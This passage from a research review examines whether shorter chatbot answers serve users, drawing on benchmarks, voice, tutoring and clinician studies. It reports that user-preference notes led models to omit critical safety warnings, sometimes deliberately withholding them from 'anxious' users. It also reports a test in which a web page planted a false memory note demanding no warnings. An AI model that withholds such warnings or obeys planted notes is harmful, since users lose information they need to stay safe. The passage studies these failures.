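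YapBench measures how much chatbots write, not what people prefer. It treats the shortest sufficient answer as best, but some of its examples show that it isn't always. Asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low rainfall and snowfall, not by heat or sand. YapBench counts this explanation as excess, but without it, a reader who expected the Sahara might think the answer was a mistake.

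Another example supports brevity. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury, then added that Pluto is larger in diameter, although the same answer gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km and Pluto's as 2,377 km. YapBench counts the useful explanation and this false addition the same way because it doesn't check the extra text for accuracy.

The best evidence that people prefer longer answers less strongly on factual questions comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. It used Arena's formula to estimate the weight on length, which was 0.334 across all requests but 0.156 when people wanted to look up a fact. In an otherwise even contest, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 58% of votes overall and 54% on factual questions. *VisionArena* found a similar difference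 for images, with less weight on length when people wanted something identified than when they wanted a description.

So people care less about length when they need less information, as the completeness explanation predicts. But they still preferred longer answers, perhaps because few voters saw a very short one. Answers to factual questions averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis, so a typical vote was between two answers that went far beyond the bare fact. We can't tell from these votes whether people would prefer a bare answer like "George Orwell" to a paragraph about him.

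Voters may also have rewarded answers for looking thorough. Miroyan and colleagues found that citations irrelevant to the claims they accompanied were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported them (weights of 0.273 and 0.285), though they stress that their analysis is correlational. A direct test would ask people to choose between YapBench's shortest sufficient answers and chatbots' longer ones.

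### The same answer read aloud

Voice assistants are a good place to look for cases where people prefer the shorter answer, because people can't skim a spoken answer as they can a written one. Researchers can present the same text in writing or aloud, which changes the time and effort a long answer takes without changing its wording.

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), González, Bansal and colleagues did this with an older question-answering system. Participants saw or heard its answers to factual questions and decided whether to accept each one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Some got a sentence of evidence from Wikipedia and others got a paragraph, which took 30 to 40 seconds to hear. The table shows how often they decided correctly.

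| | One sentence | Paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read on a screen | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| Heard | 75.6% | 70.4% |

The longer evidence made listeners less accurate. Readers were slightly more accurate with it, but that gain could easily be due to chance. Readers and listeners differed even more on the paragraph's length. Over 85% of readers thought it was the right length, while nearly 65% of listeners thought it was too long.

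Listeners also reacted to how much information a text contained. González and colleagues wrote one-sentence summaries that took as long to hear as the single sentences from Wikipedia but held more information. Listeners more often called the summaries long. An answer may therefore feel too long as much because of the effort it takes to follow as because of its duration, and even useful content adds to that effort.

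Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, found the same dislike of length in chatbot answers. They had people read or listen to GPT-4's answers to 80 requests and rate them from 0 to 2. The average rating for length was 1.70 among readers and 1.44 among listeners, and 90% of the lower ratings were because the answer was too long. Yet both groups gave the answers an average of 1.95 for helpfulness.

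People can apparently complain about an answer's length and still find it as helpful as ever, so Cho and colleagues tested whether they would prefer a shorter one. They instructed GPT-4 to be compact without leaving out key information, to use simple words and to avoid lists. Listeners preferred the new answers to the usual ones, or called it a tie, 88.3% of the time. That figure doesn't separate outright preferences from ties, and the instruction changed the style as well as the length.

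### Longer conversations before an answer

Length can also mean more exchanges instead of more words. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), 24 people put questions from Reddit to two chatbots built on GPT-4. One answered immediately, while the other first asked three, five or seven clarifying questions, depending on the participant. Half the Reddit questions suited a conversation, such as what to do when feeling lost in life, and the rest suited it less, such as where to watch a particular series. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and paid outside raters later read the conversations and scored how helpful they were.

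| Clarifying questions | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction, questions suited to conversation | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Satisfaction, other questions | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| Outside raters' helpfulness score, questions suited to conversation | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.08 | 3.89 |

Participants were more satisfied when the chatbot asked seven clarifying questions, but only on subjects that invited a conversation. An average over both kinds of subject would hide this difference. The outside raters, however, gave their lowest scores to the conversations with seven questions. Perhaps the participants valued advice that fitted their own situation, while the raters mostly noticed the repetition.

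The evidence is weak because the 4.33 comes from 12 conversations, the rise wasn't steady, and the researchers tested many differences, so a few would look significant by chance (p = 0.041 for this one). The participants' comments are at least as informative. Several said their choice of chatbot would depend on the question, and one said it would depend on being in a rush, so the same person may want a long exchange in the evening and a single line at work.

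People gave similar reasons in the health interviews by Sayres and colleagues. Those who preferred the ordinary chatbot generally said that their needs were less likely to require "zooming in" and that they found its answers comprehensive.

### Complaints and shorter defaults

Complaints that chatbots talk too much are easy to find, but they don't show that people would choose shorter answers. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. Their complaints are therefore informative, but this result is closer to a preference for longer answers levelling off than to one reversing.

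The word "verbose" is also ambiguous. The rating guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human judgments, define length relative to the request, so one answer can count as verbose and another of the same length as succinct. The guidelines reserve the top score on a five-point verbosity scale for answers that are particularly long for what the user asked, whether because of repetition or "rich and insightful detail". A count of answers that raters call verbose therefore doesn't show whether the extra length is padding or makes the answers more complete.

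Developers who respond to such complaints by shortening every answer risk making the answers worse. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its programming agent, Claude Code, less verbose. InfoQ (2026) reports that the instruction limited final responses to 100 words and the text between tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file, to 25. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality for two versions of Claude Opus, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic said the instruction had hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

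The drop was in the quality of the work, so it doesn't show that programmers prefer to read more. The text between steps may help the agent keep track of a task, much as writing out more steps helps models with maths. Users' complaints couldn't have shown the cause either, because Anthropic had made two other harmful changes that spring, each affecting different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline.

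A single word limit also doesn't account for differences between tasks. One hundred words are plenty to name the largest planet but may be too few to explain a change to a large program. Some models have a verbosity setting that lets users choose. If developers recorded the settings each person repeatedly chose for different kinds of request, they would have the data to separate differences between people from differences between tasks.

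## Are readers better informed by longer answers?

A verbosity setting lets people choose how much they read, but a shorter answer may leave out a warning they didn't know to ask for. Few researchers have measured what people learn from chatbots' answers. Those who came closest checked what longer and shorter answers contain, how often they are right, and what people do after reading them.

### What models leave out when they write less

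*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) provides the best evidence that longer answers are more complete. Many chatbots save notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. Cahyono gave five models 100 everyday questions, each with a few saved facts about the user that created a risk the question didn't mention. For example, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain.

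Every question had two or three critical items: information that could change the decision or protect the user. For the question about the generator, these were a warning never to run it indoors or in a garage, because of carbon monoxide, and advice to keep it away from doors, windows and vents. Each question also had two or three optional items, which were accurate but safe to leave out. Two AI judges checked the answers against both lists, and an item counted as missing only if both found it absent.

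Adding one line to the notes, "Prefers short, simple answers", cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, from 482 words to 38. The share of its answers that missed a critical item rose from 16% to 64%. For the other four models, the same line raised the share by 7 to 17 percentage points.

The next table combines the results for three notes: the line about short answers, a description of the user as anxious and bad with numbers, and both together. Each cell gives the figure for answers written without a note, then the figure for answers written with one.

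| Model | Median words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478, 84 | 88%, 70% | 45%, 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530, 152 | 96%, 89% | 61%, 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258, 144 | 94%, 87% | 57%, 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 279, 146 | 98%, 94% | 58%, 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 162, 108 | 97%, 94% | 47%, 40% |

All five models kept fewer critical items when they wrote less, and the shorter length itself seems to be the main reason. Answers written with one of the notes were 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical item overall, but only 3 points more likely at the same length. At equal length, the gap was larger for Gemini (10 points) and DeepSeek (6 points). DeepSeek sometimes seems to have left things out to protect the user. In 78% of cases with the note about anxiety alone, its written reasoning included a decision to leave something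 out because of the user.

This result doesn't depend on anyone preferring long answers, because the judges decided only whether each item was present. A judge's bias toward length could affect the figures only by causing mistakes about whether an item was there.

Users would struggle to notice the loss. With the line about short answers, between 78% and 96% of the answers that dropped a critical item gave no sign of it, depending on the model. Someone who asked for brevity could be happy with such an answer, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal the problem. The share of GPT-6 Luna's answers that missed a critical item also rose, from 4% to 33%, when the user had complained twice that answers were too long.

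One model wrote the questions and lists, and another checked them. Cahyono reviewed the final selection, but no doctors, lawyers or other specialists did. Cahyono also chose questions with a hidden risk, so the results don't show how often short answers leave out something important on ordinary questions, some of which, like "Who wrote 1984?", need no warning.

### Short answers that keep the essentials

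In the same table, GPT-6 Luna's answers had a median of 108 words and kept 94% of the critical items, the things the user most needed. Gemini's had a median of 478 words but kept 88%, so they left out twice as many critical items. Length is therefore a fair guide to completeness when comparing answers from the same model, but a poor one when comparing different models.

Poddar, Koley and colleagues found in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* that 12 models often wrote substantially more than necessary on five sets of questions. But choosing what to cut is hard. An ideal editor would remove every optional item before cutting any critical one. Gemini only partly did this, losing about half of the optional items it would otherwise have kept and a fifth of the critical ones.

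Cahyono tried to improve the model's choice of what to include by splitting the task in two. The model first listed one to three points the user had to know, without seeing the notes on the user's preferences. It then wrote a simple answer that had to include them. Cahyono tested this with a user whose notes mentioned anxiety and a preference for short answers, and who also asked the model to keep it simple. The share of answers missing a critical item fell from 68% to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek.

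Telling the models never to leave out anything important helped less, reducing the shares to 58% and 31%. It mainly made the models admit that they had left something out. No model returned to the level it reached without any notes about the user. Part of the improvement from the two-step method may also come from longer answers, since the required points add words.

One of Gemini's answers about the generator used only 23 words but kept most of the practical advice from its 333-word answer. It told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. But it never mentioned carbon monoxide, and it began by recommending a covered porch, which few people have 20 feet from their house. A reader who doesn't know why the distance matters might well use the porch anyway. The judges disagreed about whether this answer contained the warning against running a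 generator indoors, so that warning counted as kept under Cahyono's rule.

### Brevity and correct answers

A longer answer can contain every point on a list and still reach the wrong conclusion. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that asking large models for brief answers made them much more accurate. The study covers 31 models and 1,485 problems from standard tests of maths, science, common sense and reading comprehension, but Hakim asked only seven of the models for brief answers, and only on 115 problems where small models had beaten large ones.

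On those problems, the limit was 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension. The four larger models' median output fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The three small models' accuracy fell by about three points from 84.4%. The larger models overtook the small ones on the maths problems and one set of science problems. On reading comprehension, the larger models stayed as far behind as before, perhaps because they needed space to combine several sentences of a passage.

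The way Hakim selected the problems probably exaggerates the benefit. Large models had done badly on all 115 with the usual prompt, so almost any change of prompt was more likely to correct a wrong answer than spoil a right one. Small models had done well on the same problems, so they had more right answers to lose. Brevity could lower large models' accuracy on the 715 problems where they had beaten small ones, but Hakim didn't test those. Even if brevity did no harm on the other problems, a gain of 26 points on 115 problems would raise accuracy across all 1,485 by only about two points.

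The result is as much about the models' reasoning as about what a reader sees. The prompts didn't ask for reasoning, but the models often wrote some before answering, and the word limit covered both the reasoning and the answer. Hakim suggests that elaborating on easy problems leads large models to make mistakes. When the models had to give only the answer, accuracy fell in both groups, so some of the reasoning was useful.

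Many newer models work through a problem before writing a separate reply for the user, so either part can be long while the other is short. *The Virtues of Brevity* reports that choosing the shortest of several solutions works well for such models. This helps in getting a correct result but offers little evidence about how much of that result a model should explain to the reader.

### Do clinicians prefer less safe answers?

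If people prefer longer answers even when those answers are wrong or dangerous, their preferences may leave readers worse informed. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preferred, Not Safer* that something like this happens in medicine. More than 700 clinicians from at least 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities, with negative scores for answers that could mislead or cause harm. The answers they preferred tended to be longer than those they rejected.

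Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety, partly because the models clinicians preferred did not reliably give fewer harmful answers. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the next most preferred. But there is little sign that clinicians favoured the more harmful models. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the rate of harmful answers, yet the figures it lists for 12 models give almost no correlation (−0.06). The models also faced different cases. Only some had to interpret heart traces, for example, and answers about those were usually wrong.

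Comparing two answers to the same case avoids this problem. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who chose between the answers also scored both.

| Quality | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When a clinician scored the two answers differently for accuracy, the chosen answer had the higher score about 97% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise the many ties, which show that clinicians often choose for reasons other than safety. But when two safe answers tie on safety, it is reasonable to choose the clearer or more complete one.

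A less reassuring explanation for the close match between choices and scores is that a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything. Padding similarly raised the scores of peer reviews for qualities it couldn't have improved. Scores from clinicians who hadn't made the choice would help to rule this out.

Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different features predict the clinicians' choices, on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588. They call the second group "surface" features, but completeness is the main reason to want a longer answer. Because they analyzed all three together, we can't tell how much length mattered by itself.

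Clinicians marked down 49.6% of longer answers as inaccurate, compared with 24.1% of shorter ones. Answers to longer case descriptions also failed more often, so difficult cases may explain much of the gap. The failure rates for harmlessness, 49.7% for longer answers and 22.6% for shorter ones, are both higher than the overall rate for any of the 12 models. This suggests that the paper counts failures in two different ways, so I would put little weight on the exact figures.

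The same part of the analysis gives weak evidence that accuracy is harder to judge in longer answers. The models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate when answers were shorter (rank correlation 0.62), but there was almost no relationship when answers were longer (0.01). These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on so few models, but the difference is what we would expect if clinicians checked short answers more thoroughly than long ones.

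### Confusion after long explanations

Whether an omission harms a reader depends on what they already know. Cahyono tried to test this by having GPT-6 Luna play the user, read each answer and state a plan. About 20% of its plans were harmful or uninformed when the answering models had no notes about the user, and 22% when the notes included the user's preference for short answers. The difference could be due to chance. But Luna could supply a missing warning from its own knowledge, which many people couldn't do.

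This simulated reader did become less confident when answers were extremely short. In one test, a web page planted a false note that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings, and Gemini's median answer fell to four words. The reader's average confidence was then 63 out of 100, compared with 79 to 89 after most other answers. Such a short answer may prompt someone to look further. Long explanations can instead raise people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, as they did in an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

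In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied what students in a university course on artificial intelligence did after reading answers from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used a language model to search records of these exchanges for signs of confusion, such as a repeated question. The search found 1,718 cases, from 152 students, in which a confused student received an answer and then wrote again. The answers averaged 442 words.

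For each extra 100 words in an answer, the odds that the student's next message showed understanding were 20% lower, and the odds that it showed further confusion were 10% higher. At the average rate of understanding, 11.7%, 20% lower odds would bring the rate down to about 9.6%. Between the shortest and longest quarters of answers, the rate of understanding fell from 16.2% to 6.1%, and the rate of further confusion rose from 20.8% to 30.1%.

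Among answers of the same length, those with concrete elaboration (examples, comparisons or analogies) had about twice the odds of being followed by a sign of understanding. Examples make an answer longer, so this suggests that some additions help confused students and others don't. However, only 90 answers contained such elaboration, and about 19 of those were followed by a sign of understanding.

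Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of the questions could explain the result for length. Suppose 100 students have an easy problem and 100 have a hard one. The tutor gives long answers to 20 of the students with the easy problem and 80 of those with the hard one, and short answers to the rest. Whether the answer is long or short, 16% of students with the easy problem understand it, and 6% of those with the hard one do. Overall, 14% of the students who got short answers understand, compared with 8% of those who got long ones, even though length has no effect. Longer answers could even help with hard problems and might still look harmful in the overall figures.

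The measure of understanding is also rough. Students counted as having understood if they wrote "I see" or changed the subject, but people also change the subject when they give up. Long answers give students more to ask about, so a student who has understood may stay on the same topic and not be counted. Sharmin and colleagues describe their measure as a sign that the conversation has moved on, not as a test of learning.

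### When extra words help people follow an answer

A much larger analysis suggests the opposite. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) studied more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that people had with ChatGPT and Gemini. They looked for people repeating a request and people saying they didn't understand an answer. On both subjects, people repeated requests less often when answers were longer. Each extra word multiplied the odds of a repeated request by 0.997, or about a quarter lower odds for every 100 words.

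This is what we would expect if fuller answers save people from asking again. Wang and colleagues also adjusted for the topic and for what the person was trying to do, such as looking up a fact or comparing products, which removes some of the differences in difficulty that complicate the tutoring result. But even after this adjustment, people using Gemini had about four times the odds of repeating a request as people using ChatGPT, so the analysis must leave out something important about the chatbots or their users. People also stop asking when they give up, so the absence of a repeated request doesn't always mean the answer helped.

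In conversations about money, longer answers went with fewer requests for clarification when density was low, but with more when it was high. Wang and colleagues measured density by dividing the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives by the number of other words.

One explanation is that spending more words on each point may make an answer easier to follow, while adding more points gives the reader more to keep in mind. A sentence explaining how interest builds up on a loan probably has more linking words than a list of six loan terms. If that explanation is right, some text that looks like padding helps people understand. But real filler is also full of short linking words, and this measure doesn't distinguish it from a useful explanation. The pattern also didn't appear in the conversations about health, so it may not apply to other subjects.

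In the conversations about money, longer answers went with fewer signs of misunderstanding when the answers were hard to read, but with more when they were easy to read. Reading ease here is a formula based on the length of words and sentences, so it doesn't measure whether the ideas are difficult or how many of them depend on each other. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple sentences can still add up to a lot to take in.

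For both subjects, more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests when answers were short, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer. In conversations about money, it disappeared at about 600 words. Voters on Compar:IA also favoured answers with varied vocabulary, which may be partly because those answers were easier to use, at least when they were short.

### Length and spotting mistakes

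People who understand an answer should be more likely to notice when it is wrong. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, people had an estimated 54% chance of noticing a mistake in the medium-length replies, which did best, compared with 25% in short replies and 31% in long ones.

These figures come from only 24 people, who judged 15 answers to critical-thinking questions. Seven of the 15 were wrong, so each length group had about two or three wrong answers. A single obvious mistake could account for the medium group's advantage. The longest answer was 150 words, which is short for a chatbot.

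Medium answers could still plausibly work best in this test because of how the researchers made answers wrong. They changed the conclusion but left the reasoning alone, so a reader could catch the mistake by noticing that the two didn't match. A short answer may give too little reasoning to reveal the mismatch, while a long one may make it harder to notice. The researchers propose repeating the experiment with versions of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information, which would show whether length itself makes the difference.
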